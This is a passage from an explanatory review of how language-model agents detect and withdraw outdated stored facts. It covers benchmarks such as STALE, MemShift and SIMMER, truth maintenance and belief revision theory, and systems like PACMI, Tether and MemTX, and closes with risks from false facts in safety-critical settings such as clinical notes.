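| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 26.9 | 54.4 |

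When Xiong and colleagues turned off the search for implicit conflicts, TRACE's score with Qwen fell from 52.3% to 26.5%, slightly below the 28.3% of a baseline that retrieves old and new entries together. TRACE had no consistent advantage on Memora, a benchmark whose conversations contain explicit replacements. Ordinary storage rules already handle those updates, so the extra model calls are worth making only where conflicts are implicit.

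CUPMem was more accurate than TRACE but used many more tokens. On 60 of the scenarios, with Qwen, CUPMem scored 80.6% and used about 2 million tokens per scenario, while TRACE scored 58.9% and used about 500,000. The simpler methods used about 220,000.

In that smaller test, TRACE scored 73.3% for agents that left early in the history and 43.3% for those that left later. All the agents returned at the end of the same 50 conversations, so those that left later were away for less time, which contradicts Xiong and colleagues' explanation that longer absences caused the decline. Each group had 20 scenarios, so the difference may come partly from which scenarios were in each group.

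These scores can't be compared directly with the original STALE results. Gemini 3 Flash scored 70.3% without TRACE, while the more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 46% on propagated conflicts in Chao and colleagues' test. Xiong and colleagues used a different grader, GPT-5.6 Terra, and gave the model retrieved entries instead of the full history. Either difference could have a large effect on the scores.

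### Withdrawn information that stays in the prompt

Even after a system has found a conflict, the old fact may remain in the model's prompt. In the simplest experiments on this, a text repeatedly assigns new values to the same variable, and the model has to give the latest one. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Context Changes* that Qwen2.5-7B was nearly perfect on long texts without reassignments. With reassignments, 331 of its 333 errors were old values of the right variable.

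Newer models handle this simple version well. With 256 old values in the text, GPT-4o gave an old value on 32 of 36 prompts, but GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 correctly. On procurement and scheduling decisions with changing constraints, four reasoning models each chose the best action on 88 to 95 of 96 prompts.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse on logs of 2,048 operations that moved items among 16 slots. GPT-5.6 Sol identified the current contents of a slot in 9 of 40 cases and Opus in 18, although nine of Opus's answers hit the length limit. Both answered all 40 correctly when given a snapshot of the final state. They could use the current facts but had trouble working them out from the history.

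The smaller models' errors had a different cause. The current value was present in their internal activity, but they did not use it. Guo and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read the current value from that activity. When a model answered with an old value, the classifier still gave the current one an average probability of 85% for Qwen2.5-7B and 82% for a Llama model. In Qwen, wrong answers came with more attention to the old values, and redirecting attention to the current value corrected most such errors in several model families. Redirecting attention requires access to a model's internals, which people using a model through a company's interface usually don't have.

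Labelling the old fact as out of date may not be enough either. Moving a clearly labelled mention of an old value closer to the question raised Qwen's rate of old-value answers from 14.8% to 36.7%. GPT-4o gave no old values in either position. Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, also found that in eight of nine open models, a value kept influencing later predictions after it had been corrected. This influence shifts probabilities but doesn't always change the answer.

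Telling a model to forget earlier values helps only a little. In *Unable to Forget* (2025), such instructions improved accuracy by less than ten percentage points after 100 updates, and many of the errors shifted to values that came just before the instruction. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) reports that in all 39 models tested, old values interfered with new ones more than new values interfered with old ones, and that more than 97% of wrong answers showed no sign of uncertainty.

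A correction works better if it is specific. In *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026), a small model recovered from its error 42% of the time after a generic correction, but this rate fell to 4% as the error became entrenched over eight turns. When the correction addressed the specific error, the rate fell only from 79% to 50%. Specific corrections lost their advantage once a compressed memory had dropped the source information. On arithmetic, a frontier model then recovered in none of the cases, no better than the small model.

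### Telling the failures apart

In one of TRACE's failures on STALE, a user who liked predictable outings had started exploring unfamiliar neighbourhoods without a plan. TRACE retrieved both facts but did not confirm that they conflicted, and the agent failed all three tests. The system needed a better verifier. A stronger instruction to ignore outdated facts would not have helped, because nothing had marked the old preference as outdated.

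In the other, a user had given up personal devices and now borrowed whatever tablet was available. TRACE detected the change, removed the old fact and supplied the new one. When the user then asked about a software licence tied to a single machine, the agent did not apply the new fact. It declined to recommend anything, saying it lacked details about the user's software and finances.

A developer can separate these cases by first checking whether the system marked the old entry as outdated. If it didn't, detection failed, and the developer can widen the search for conflicts, improve the check of each one, or have the agent make a fresh observation. EvoBelief, for example, detected the silent change of keys in MiniGrid because its prediction failed when the agent acted on it. If the system did mark the entry, the developer can repeat the request with the old text removed from the prompt. If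 the answer improves, the old text was probably misleading the model, and the system should keep it out of the prompt or block its use in code. If the answer is still wrong, the agent needs help applying the new fact, such as a step that checks each plan against it.

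## Withdrawing a fact and what was built on it

Once a system has established that a stored fact is wrong or out of date, it has to do something about the entry. Suppose the store contains "the mug is in cupboard 1" and the agent has just found the mug in the sink. The program that manages the store has four options:

| Option | What the program does | Can a plan still rely on the old fact? | Can the agent look up where the mug used to be? |
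|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | Removes the entry | No | No |
| Overwrite | Changes the entry to "the mug is in the sink" | No | No |
| Lower the confidence | Keeps the entry with a lower score | Yes | Yes |
| Mark as withdrawn | Keeps the entry but bars plans from using it | No | Yes |

Lowering the confidence score is the only option that doesn't count as retraction, and the planner can still act on the fact afterward. Deleting or overwriting the fact destroys its history. Overwriting also requires a new value, which the agent doesn't have if it has only found the cupboard empty.

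None of these options deals with other entries that depend on the old one. If the agent has also stored "everything for making tea is in cupboard 1", it will keep using that statement after the mug's entry is gone. To find it, the system needs a record of what each entry depends on.

### Storing the reasons for a belief

Computer scientists worked on this problem long before language models. In 1979 Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system, a program that runs alongside a reasoning program and records the reasons for each of its beliefs. Whenever the reasoner draws a conclusion, the system stores a justification, which lists the beliefs that the conclusion follows from. A belief can have several justifications. It is "in" as long as at least one of them is valid, meaning that every belief on its list is also in. When no valid justification is left, the belief is "out", and the reasoner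 stops relying on it without assuming that it is false.

The frozen lake gives a small example. Suppose the agent has fallen at (1,0), (2,1) and (0,2), and the extractor has guessed that (0,3) and (1,2) are holes too. The second guess is false. The agent has drawn three conclusions from these entries:

| Conclusion | Justification |
|---|---|
| "(1,1) is a dead end" | (1,0), (2,1) and (1,2) are holes |
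| "Moving right from (0,1) is useless" | Either (0,2) is a hole, or (0,3) and (1,2) both are |
| "The goal is out of reach" | (1,0) is a hole, (1,1) is a dead end, and moving right from (0,1) is useless |

The second conclusion has two justifications because (0,2) would be a dead end even if it were ice, as long as both squares beyond it were holes.

Now the system withdraws "(1,2) is a hole". The dead end at (1,1) loses its only justification, so the system withdraws it too, along with "the goal is out of reach". "Moving right from (0,1) is useless" loses one justification, but the system keeps it because the fall at (0,2) still supports it. The agent can now try (1,2), and it still avoids the real hole at (0,2). If the system later reinstated the entry for (1,2), it would restore both withdrawn conclusions without new reasoning.

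LWM-Planner would need this for any such conclusion that the extractor wrote into the list, but not for its plans, because it searches again before every move.

Two beliefs can also justify each other. Suppose a model reads "(1,1) is a dead end" and infers that (1,2) must be a hole. Each statement now has a justification that cites the other, and a program that only checked whether a belief still had a justification would never withdraw either. A truth maintenance system therefore accepts only support that leads back to something outside the circle, such as an observation. One way to ensure this is to mark everything that depends on a withdrawn belief as "out", then restore whatever still has independent support.

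A justification can also require that some belief be absent. For example, the agent might treat (2,2) as safe unless an entry records a hole there. Adding that entry would withdraw the conclusion, even though no earlier entry had changed.

### Tracking sets of assumptions

Doyle's system has to work out again what is in and out whenever an assumption changes. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) avoids most of this work by labelling each conclusion with the sets of assumptions under which it holds. In the lake example, the dead end at (1,1) has one set, the holes at (1,0), (2,1) and (1,2). "Moving right from (0,1) is useless" has two sets: the hole at (0,2) alone, and the holes at (0,3) and (1,2) together. A conclusion holds if the reasoner currently accepts every assumption in at least one of its sets. To withdraw an assumption, the reasoner stops accepting it, and the labels stay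 as they are.

The system also records sets of assumptions that cannot all be true, which de Kleer calls nogoods. For example, holes at (1,0), (2,1), (0,2) and (1,2) would together fence the agent in, but the lake always has a safe path, so the entries for these four holes form a nogood. If the store also records that the agent fell at the first three, the entry for (1,2) must be false.

De Kleer developed the idea partly to diagnose faulty circuits, where each assumption is that one component works and a contradiction narrows the fault to a few components. The database can contain contradictions because the system can identify which conclusions each one affects. However, a conclusion that can be derived in many ways can collect a very large number of sets of assumptions.

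### Giving up as little as possible

When a contradiction could come from any of several beliefs, something has to decide which to give up. In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published what became the standard theory of this choice, the AGM model. Its guiding principle is minimal change. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains it, an agent should give up beliefs only when forced to, and then as few as possible. The model defines the removal of a belief p from a set of beliefs K as

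K ÷ p = ⋂ γ(K ⊥ p)

The set K contains the agent's beliefs and everything that follows from them. To withdraw a belief p, the agent starts with K ⊥ p, the collection of the largest subsets of K that do not imply p. Adding any other belief from K to one of these subsets would make it imply p. The function γ selects the best of these subsets, and the agent keeps the beliefs that all the selected subsets share.

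This simplified example uses only the four entries that together imply p, "the goal is out of reach", and leaves out everything else that follows from them. Dropping any one entry removes that implication, so the largest subsets that don't imply p are the four subsets of three entries. If the agent ranks entries from falls above guesses, γ selects the subset without (1,2), and the agent loses only the guess. If it has no preference, γ selects all four subsets. No entry is in all of them, so the agent loses all four entries, including three that record real holes.

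Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by how much they explain, so that an agent would generally keep a law of nature and give up a single observation. This ranking would work badly for a language-model agent, because its general rules are often guesses that a model made from a few episodes.

The most disputed part of the theory is the Recovery postulate, which requires that removing a belief and then adding it back restore everything:

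K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p

The encyclopedia gives a counterexample. Someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any children. Later, a reliable source reports that she had a child. Recovery would bring back both the son and the daughter, though the only evidence for them was the novel. A truth maintenance system would not restore either belief if it had stored the novel as the justification for both, because that justification would still be invalid.

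### How Zep closes outdated facts

Zep, one of the memory systems that did poorly on STALE's tests of implicit conflicts, keeps its facts in a graph and marks outdated ones as expired. According to the survey *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026), its engine, Graphiti, uses two timelines, one for when a fact was true in the world and one for when the system held it on record. Each fact can therefore have four times attached. For the mug they might be:

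| Time | What it marks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Start of validity | The fact became true | Monday, 9:00: someone put the mug in cupboard 1 |
| Creation | The system stored the fact | Monday, 10:00 |
| End of validity | The fact stopped being true | Tuesday, 14:00: someone moved the mug to the sink |
| Expiry | The system stopped treating the fact as current | Wednesday, 9:00: the agent heard about the move |

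If the agent looked for the mug in cupboard 1 on Tuesday evening, these times show that it did so because the store still placed the mug there, although it was already in the sink. Two timelines can also distinguish a misreading from a change. A fact that used to be true is given the time it stopped being true, while one that was never true has only the times when the store created and expired it, with no period of validity.

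*Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026) lists several other systems that keep history in similar ways, including APEX-MEM, which only adds information and, when a question comes in, works out what is current.

Zep's approach works when a new fact contradicts an old one. "The mug is in the sink" contradicts "the mug is in cupboard 1", but it doesn't contradict a stored plan to fetch the mug from the cupboard. Graphs of this kind may attach the original episode to each fact as provenance, as *Time and Space* (2026) describes. This shows where a fact came from, but not which conclusions depend on it. He, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Grounded Continuation* that Zep does not explicitly maintain links from premises to conclusions.

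### PACMI: spreading a change along links

PACMI, a system from October 2026, adds those links. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, describe it as a truth maintenance system for memories in ordinary language. It gives every stored record one of four states, which raise or lower the record's rank when the agent asks about the present:

| State | Meaning | Change to the ranking score |
|---|---|---|
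| Active | The record supports current reasoning | +0.12 |
| Needs verification | Something the record depends on has changed | +0.04 |
| Historical only | The record is mainly for questions about the past | −0.10 |
| Superseded | Newer evidence has replaced the record | −0.22 |

For questions explicitly about the past, PACMI favours the last two states instead.

Suppose the store contains "Hotel X has rooms on 10 January". That record supports the claim that Hotel X suits the trip, and a decision to book the hotel uses the claim. Then the agent learns that the hotel is sold out. PACMI does the following:

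1. A language model compares the news with the stored records and labels each pair, for example as an update, a contradiction or unrelated. Fixed rules then limit which labels can count.
2. The record about available rooms becomes superseded.
3. The program follows the links out from that record. A "supports" link changes the claim to needs verification, and a "used by" link changes the decision to historical only.
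4. If several paths reach the same record, it takes whichever state is further down the table. Records that no path reaches stay active, even if their wording resembles that of the superseded one.
5. When the user asks a question, a language model checks whether it assumes something superseded. If it does, PACMI adds the old and new facts to the prompt for the answer.

PACMI has no equivalent of Doyle's rule that a conclusion stands if a second justification still supports it. In the lake example, PACMI would mark "moving right from (0,1) is useless" as needing verification once the fact about (1,2) was withdrawn, even though the fall at (0,2) still supports that conclusion.

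Wang and colleagues tested PACMI on 100 cases, each with six stored records, one piece of news and three questions. One question asks about the present, one presupposes the outdated fact, and one asks about the past. The rivals include adaptations of CUPMem, the prototype from the STALE study, and of A-MEM, which links notes with related meanings. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

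| Method | Present | False premise | Past | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACMI | 100 | 97 | 100 | 99 |
| Adapted A-MEM | 100 | 71 | 100 | 90 |
| Adapted CUPMem | 97 | 43 | 100 | 80 |
| Retrieval by similarity and recency | 100 | 39 | 95 | 78 |
| Retrieval by similarity | 95 | 28 | 100 | 74 |
| Rewriting records in place | 100 | 47 | 42 | 63 |

On 300 questions, PACMI made 3 errors and the next-best system made 29, a difference far too large to be due to chance. But most of the advantage comes from PACMI's check for false premises, which the other systems lacked. Without it, PACMI made about 50 errors, more than the adapted A-MEM.

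Following the links made much less difference. With that step turned off, PACMI made 11 errors instead of 3 (p = 0.057, just above the usual threshold of 0.05). That p-value fits the error counts only if the two versions failed on entirely different questions, so following the links corrected 11 answers and made three others wrong. The links were also rarely needed in this test, because the store held only six records and the prompt had room for five. The prompt nearly always included the news itself, and the model could work out the consequences from that.

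Rewriting facts in place gave correct answers to every question about the present but to only 42% of those about the past, because it had replaced the old values. This loss differs from the damage done by repeated consolidation, since it came from a single rewrite that worked as intended. It is a good argument for marking facts as withdrawn instead of overwriting them, and the argument does not depend on the links.

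The biggest limitation is that the benchmark's builders supplied the links between stored records, so PACMI did not have to find any. Every case also has the same chain of three records, so a program that follows the links correctly will always assign the right states. PACMI's perfect score for assigning states therefore shows only that the code works, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. They say the missing experiment is a comparison of perfect links, links written by a language model, and links with deliberate errors.

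### Tether: recording the links during a conversation

In another October 2026 paper with Yiqi Wang as first author, *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, Wang, Wu and colleagues test whether a language model can write the links itself. They study an assistant that checks software and other objects before publishing them. The checks take time or money, so the assistant stores each verdict to avoid repeating the check.

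In one simulated history, the assistant checks a library called grouse. The library uses a model called aspen, and a key called onyx signs the model. All three pass. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions that someone has revoked the key, without mentioning the library. Six sessions after that, the user asks the assistant to publish grouse. The memory still contains the true statement that grouse passed its check, but grouse would now fail. The rule is

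pass(v) = own(v) ∧ pass(u₁) ∧ pass(u₂) ∧ …

An object passes if it has no fault of its own and everything it depends on also passes. There are no alternative justifications here, so if one object fails, everything that depends on it, directly or indirectly, fails too.

Tether, the system in the paper, adds one field to each stored verdict that lists the exact versions of the objects the verdict depends on. The language model that writes the memory fills in this field as it records the verdict, when the relevant text is usually still in its context. Before the assistant reads the memory, a program follows these links through the whole store. If anything the verdict depends on, directly or indirectly, has failed, or the store mentions a newer version of it, the program shows the verdict as unsettled. The assistant sees that it needs to check again but never sees the links.

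The main test covered 2,903 objects in simulated software, research and manufacturing projects, with OpenAI's gpt-6-luna in every role. The second column gives the share of objects that the assistant published although something they rested on had failed:

| Memory | Published despite a failure upstream | Checks per object |
|---|---|---|
| None; the assistant checks everything | 0% | 1.00 |
| Plain facts | 61.9% | 0.27 |
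| Mem0 | 42.2% | 0.50 |
| A-MEM | 8.9% | 0.86 |
| Graphiti | 8.7% | 0.83 |
| Plain facts; any failure unsettles every earlier verdict | 0.3% | 0.83 |
| Tether | 0.3% | 0.63 |

Tether was nearly as safe as checking everything and needed 37% fewer checks. A-MEM and Graphiti were fairly safe, mainly because the assistant rechecked most objects anyway. In a smaller test, where the assistant was told to rely on what the memory showed, it published 37% of the affected objects with A-MEM, 26% with Graphiti and 12% with Tether.

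With plain facts, the assistant made more errors on objects further from the failure. It published 55% of the affected objects one link away and 71% of those three or more links away. When it relied on an outdated verdict and its prompt contained nothing about the failed object, it published 645 of 657 objects. A smarter model could not have done much better without a check, because the prompt would have been the same if nothing had failed. Even when both the writer and the assistant were shown the whole store, the assistant published 25% of the affected objects.

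Closing contradicted facts worked only partly in Graphiti. Of 240 revocations, 56 produced no fact about the revoked object, apparently because Graphiti stores relations between two things and a revocation often involves only one. Graphiti closed only 90 of 184 earlier facts recording that a revoked object had passed.

Tether determines which verdicts to withhold each time the assistant reads the memory, and never stores the result. When Wang and colleagues instead stored the withdrawn verdicts as "unsettled", unsafe publications rose from 0.3% to 2.0%. The model that wrote later entries read these "unsettled" values, which no conversation had stated, and then left more failed objects marked as passing.

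Tether is designed to be cautious about new versions. Of the verdicts that were still correct, it withdrew 9.6% because the store mentioned a newer version of something they relied on. A fresh check does not clear this warning, so the assistant must run another check before each use of the older version.

### Noticing a change and repairing the fact

Tether can leave the repair to an outside tool that always gives the right verdict. Many derived facts have no such tool, so a language model has to derive them again. *MemShift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) is a benchmark that measures the two steps separately. It simulates a year of one person's emails, calendar, contacts and other records, from which a memory derives 48 items. Most can be read straight from a record, but six require applying the person's own definition to many records. For instance, "important contacts" are people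 with at least a set number of one-off meetings over a set number of recent days.

Among the items whose correct value has changed, the share that the memory gets right is

Update = (1 − m)r + ma

Here m is the share of changes the memory misses, r is how often it correctly repairs the changes it detects, and a is how often it happens to be right about the changes it misses. If a memory misses 20% of changes, repairs 90% of the rest correctly and is right about 10% of those it missed, it scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%.

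Two memories can have similarly low scores for different reasons. After the person changed some definitions, one memory failed to detect the changes and never withdrew anything, and it was correct on 7.5% of the affected definition items. Another detected nearly every change and had a language model, Qwen3.5-9B, derive the items again, but the model derived the wrong values for most of them, and the memory was correct on 6.7%.

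None of the four open-weight models derived more than 25% of the changed definition items correctly after any kind of change. Exact recomputation, which applies the benchmark's own rules to the records, got at least 91% right, but this is an upper limit because a real memory would not have those rules. More realistically, the model can write a small program for each definition and run it on the records. After changes to the records, Qwen's programs raised accuracy on these items by 57 percentage points over its own answers, compared with 83 points for exact recomputation.

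A stronger model can do the repair directly if it has all the evidence. Claude Sonnet 5.5 derived 92% of the changed definition items correctly when it received every relevant record, but 50% when it received only a selection. Reading every record took up to 44,000 tokens per item. Qwen got 7% right with every record, so missing evidence was not its main problem.

Perfect links between each fact and what was built on it would solve only part of the problem for an agent's fact store. Withdrawing "the safe route starts right, down, right" stops that fact from causing further harm, but the model can then write a replacement that is also wrong.

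### When nobody recorded the dependency

Following links takes almost no time. Tether searches its store in about 0.07 milliseconds per request, and He and colleagues' program finds everything that depends on a withdrawn statement in under a microsecond after 2,000 turns of conversation. Recording the links is harder, and a program can't follow a dependency that was never recorded.

In Tether's main test, each relation appeared in the same session as the verdict that depended on it, and the model recorded 99.8% of the links. Wang and colleagues then moved the relations to sessions of their own:

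| When the user stated the relation | Links recorded | Published despite a failure upstream |
|---|---|---|
| In the same session as the check | 100% | 0.6% |
| In an earlier session | 84.0% | 9.4% |
| In a later session | 65.8% | 22.1% |

The assistant published 1 of 370 affected objects when the chain of links was complete, and 40 of 81 when a link was missing. Longer chains are more likely to break. If each link is missing with probability p, a chain of d links breaks with probability 1 − (1 − p)^d. With 10% of links missing, a chain of three breaks 27% of the time.

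A weaker model also leaves more gaps. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B writing the memory, Tether published 30% of the affected objects. About half of these errors came from missing links and the rest from failures that the model had not recorded. Every relation was explicit in the simulated conversations, so a model that had to infer relations would probably miss more. Earlier systems avoid the problem. MemTX, for example, repairs dependent records only when their dependencies have been declared.

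Even a careful list of sources can't capture some dependencies. "My important contacts are Ana and Ben" may cite every meeting with Ana and Ben, but a run of new meetings with Chloé makes it false without changing any of the cited records. The fact depends on there being no other qualifying meetings, a kind of absence that Doyle's justifications can express. In Xu and colleagues' tests, a memory that monitored only the records its model had cited missed 17% of changed items after records changed and 32% after definitions changed. Most of the misses involved records that became relevant later or dropped out of the time window.

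A model can also depend on text that it would not cite. In Zhang and colleagues' puzzle experiments, merely seeing old entries made a model's new ones worse. The system could list everything in the prompt as a possible source, but then it would withdraw nearly everything after one change. Xu and colleagues tried a similar approach, withdrawing an item whenever anything new arrived in a source it drew on, such as the calendar. This missed almost no changes, but it also withdrew over 99% of the items that were still correct.

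### Rechecking or rebuilding instead

The simplest alternative is to recheck everything after any failure. In the main test, this was as safe as Tether but needed 32% more checks. When relations arrived in separate sessions, it was much safer than Tether, publishing none of the 451 affected objects. Wang and colleagues conclude that an agent with incomplete links should still verify everything if even one failure is unacceptable. However, rechecking requires a reliable check that does no harm, which isn't available on the frozen lake, where the only way to check a hole is to step into it.

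Withdrawing too much can also cause losses. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) calculate them for a small example in *The Value of Memory in Language Agents*. One project is either finished or not, another has an audit that is either valid or not, and a joint release needs both the finished project and the valid audit. Each possibility is equally likely. A wrong decision about either project loses 1/4, and a wrong decision about the release loses 1/2. When the audit turns out to be invalid, an agent that keeps its old plan loses 1/4 on average. An agent that withdraws only the audit and updates the release loses nothing. An agent that resets both projects loses 1/8 on average, because half the time it repeats finished work.

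The other alternative is to go back to the original records. This avoids the need for links between facts, but a model still has to interpret the records correctly. Xu and colleagues compared several approaches with Qwen3.5-9B, and the table gives the percentage of changed items that each got right:

| Approach | Records revised | Definitions changed | Records deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep old facts and only add new ones | 62.8 | 26.9 | 9.0 |
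| Search the raw records for each question | 61.0 | 25.3 | 71.3 |
| Refresh stored facts with the model | 68.3 | 27.1 | 58.2 |
| Refresh stored facts with exact recomputation | 93.1 | 91.6 | 73.1 |

Going back to the records helped most after a deletion, since a search can't return a record that no longer exists. It did not help when the definitions changed, because the model still had to apply the new ones. Rebuilding can also repeat the original mistake. If a model misread a log and concluded that a closed drawer was locked, it may misread that log again.

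A small store like LWM-Planner's suits a mix of recomputing some facts and storing links for others. The game's log records every fall in the same wording, so a short program could rebuild the list of observed holes exactly, without a language model or stored links. This would remove the false hole at (1,2), because the log records no fall there. Links would matter only for facts that a program can't easily recompute, such as general rules and guesses about unvisited squares. For those, the system could at least mark which entries are guesses, so that it can recheck them first when the listed holes leave no path to the goal.

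## Using learned facts where mistakes are dangerous or permanent

Retracting a false fact corrects the fact store, but it can't undo what the agent did while relying on that fact. On the frozen lake this matters little, because a fall loses one point and the next episode starts from the same square. Holt and colleagues warned about false facts particularly in safety-critical applications, where the agent may not get another attempt.

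A setting is safety-critical for an agent that learns facts if mistakes cause severe harm, the agent cannot undo its actions, and people discover errors late or never. A wrong drug dose can meet all three conditions, while an email sent to the wrong person is permanent but usually harmless.

LWM-Planner drops a fact when a later observation contradicts it. If a household robot has wrongly stored "the gas is off", that observation may be a fire. The robot might never discover the opposite error, a false warning that the gas is on, for the same reason that the agent on the frozen lake never tests an imaginary hole. EvoBelief runs an experiment first, but this doesn't help if the only available experiment is dangerous, such as lighting a match.

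When harm is delayed, the trajectory may not even include the accident. If a robot's cooking makes someone ill the next day, the record ends with a finished dinner, and an extractor would treat the episode as a success and learn from it.

The required confidence also rises with the stakes. Suppose that acting on a fact gains b if the fact is true and loses L if it is false, and that the fact is true with probability p. Acting pays off on average when

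pb > (1 − p)L, or p > L / (L + b)

If the loss from acting on a wrong fact equals the gain from acting on a right one, the probability that the fact is right only has to exceed 50%, but it has to exceed 99.9% if the loss is 1,000 times the gain. None of the memory systems that Chen and colleagues tested on HaluMem reached 62% accuracy, and the reported figures for the later MemReader models are 91% to 96%. Trial and error would rarely be enough to establish 99.9% reliability, because by the rule of three it takes about 3,000 successes in a row to show that a fact fails less than 0.1% of the time.

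### Errors that give no signal

*SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) measured how often language models' plans contain errors that the environment doesn't reveal when they happen. The paper's simulated kitchen has 77 actions and 262 objects, based on recipes from wikiHow and Instructables. For each of 100 dishes, a model read a task description and wrote the full sequence of actions. A program then carried out the plan and tracked conditions that simpler simulators ignore, such as which surfaces raw meat has touched.

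An immediate failure stops the plan, as when the agent tries to chop something without holding a knife. A latent failure spoils the result even though every step succeeds, as when a robot slices raw chicken on a board, cooks the chicken, and then cuts salad vegetables on the unwashed board. Lu and colleagues class this failure as irreversible because no later step makes the salad safe. Forgetting to salt a soup is also a latent failure, but it is reversible.

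In a test of six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, 29% to 56% of the plans had a latent failure and 20% to 45% had an irreversible one, depending on the model. No model wrote more than 17 faultless plans out of 100.

Lu and colleagues also compared four ways of planning with GPT-5.4. ReAct and a similar method, Inner Monologue, received an update from the simulator after every step, while the other two wrote the whole plan in advance. The middle columns give the average number of failures per plan.

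| Method | Immediate | Latent | Irreversible | Faultless plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan written in advance | 1.75 | 1.11 | 0.55 | 13% |
| ReAct | 0.06 | 1.98 | 0.76 | 10% |
| Inner Monologue | 0.28 | 1.91 | 0.81 | 15% |
| Plan written in advance, with foresight | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 54% |

Feedback nearly eliminated the immediate failures, but latent failures became more common. Lu and colleagues explain that the feedback contains no sign of a latent failure, and that the extra steps an agent takes while replanning give it more chances to cause one. An agent that corrects its facts when observations contradict them would have the same problem. It would soon fix a false entry about which drawer holds the knife, but it could keep a false entry that the board is clean indefinitely.

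The foresight method works better because the model has to predict what each action will change, check for hazards, and revise the action before committing to it. The hazard check is essential, since when the model only tracked the state of the kitchen, its plans still averaged 1.13 latent failures.

None of these errors came from a learned fact, because the models had no memory of earlier tasks. Each plan misjudged the kitchen once. The failure rates also depend on the researchers' rules for what counts as unsafe, which put a stove left on in the same latent category as contaminated food.

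### Objects that are not in the room

*HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) studied what language models do when a robot's instructions don't match its surroundings. It tested 12 models on a total of 2,574 prompts based on two household simulators, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR. Each prompt contained a task and a list of the objects in the scene. The model had to turn the task into formal goals, such as "soap inside washing machine", for a planner to carry out.

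The researchers changed the prompts by mentioning an object that wasn't in the scene, removing one that the task required, or swapping in an unrelated scene with none of the required objects. For VirtualHome, the table shows the percentage of objects in the model's goals that did not exist in the scene.

| Model | Original prompt | Absent object mentioned | Required object removed | Unrelated scene |
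|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 3.7 | 25.6 | 20.4 | 38.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.5 | 12.8 | 22.8 | 37.6 |
| GPT-4o | 1.0 | 2.9 | 7.6 | 36.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1 | 2.2 | 16.6 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 6.0 |

A fourth test replaced object names with synonyms and counted it as an error if the model wrote "washing machine" for "washer". That matters when a planner needs exact names, but the model hasn't invented anything.

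When a scene is unrelated to the task, the right response is to set no goals. Only Gemini 2.0 Flash ever explained that it couldn't do the task, and it didn't always do so. Three of the smaller models at first included 66% to 71% of the missing objects in their goals. After feedback that named the objects they had invented, they still included 25% to 42%.

A model could also go wrong without inventing anything. One model, given the task of turning on a washing machine in a scene that contained only a bathroom and a shower, set the goal of turning on the shower.

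These too were one-off misstatements. The models stored nothing, no robot acted on the goals, and all the models are now old. A robot that wrongly states once that there is a dishwasher affects one plan, but if it stores "there is a dishwasher beside the sink", every plan for washing up will rely on that entry until the robot finds a bare wall there. Discovering the error this way does little harm unless the robot is carrying knives and puts them somewhere unsafe, which is the kind of damage Chakraborty and colleagues warn about.

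### False statements in patient records

An AI scribe is a program that listens to a medical consultation and drafts the note for the patient's record. It uses a language model to extract statements from the conversation, similar to how this kind of agent learns facts, and other clinicians may rely on those statements years later.

In July and August 2024, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis used an AI scribe to draft 7,545 notes. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports their ratings of 356 of the drafts, usually made on the day of the visit. The physicians scored each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. The last column shows how many scores were 4 or 5.

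| Error in the draft | Share of notes | Share of notes with serious risk |
|---|---|---|
| Left out something important | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Invented something | 11.5% | 2.5% |
| Included or attributed a real remark wrongly | 9.3% | 1.4% |
| Showed bias | 1.1% | 0.6% |

Nineteen notes (5.3%) had at least one error that posed a serious risk. One draft wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes, and another added an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain. In a less serious case, the scribe recorded a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's.

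The physicians were volunteers who rated their own patients' notes and used their own judgement of severity, so the rates may not hold elsewhere. Taylor and colleagues also measured false extraction only in drafts, and did not track whether any error stayed in a patient's record or whether anyone later acted on it.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes an evaluation by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences from AI-written notes. They found that 1.47% of the sentences were hallucinated, and that 44% of those could affect diagnosis or treatment. Even this low rate per sentence could put errors in many notes. If errors were independent, a 20-sentence note would have a 26% chance of containing at least one.

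*Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* reports that, in an outpatient trial, 47% of the staff who answered a survey had seen hallucinations, including false entries about medications and drug allergies. This figure includes anyone who had noticed even one, so it is a poor measure of how often hallucinations occur.

No published account seems to document a link between an accident and a fact that a language model had extracted and stored. The case for caution therefore rests on separate measurements of false extraction, undetected planning errors and false entries that remain stored. None of these measurements traces a false fact from its source to an injury.

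### Separating what an agent stores from what it acts on

Preventing such an injury requires a check between the fact store and the action. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) presents a system that adds this check for beliefs that several agents share. The system borrows the idea from databases, where a program can prepare a change without making it final. Similarly, recording a belief in MemTX does not by itself make it a basis for action.

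In their running example, a customer-support agent looks up order 841 and wants to record that the order qualifies for a refund. The agent works inside a transaction, a group of steps that starts from a fixed snapshot of the store. Its new record begins as tentative, and agents that read only committed records can't see it. When the agent asks to commit the record, MemTX runs four checks in order:

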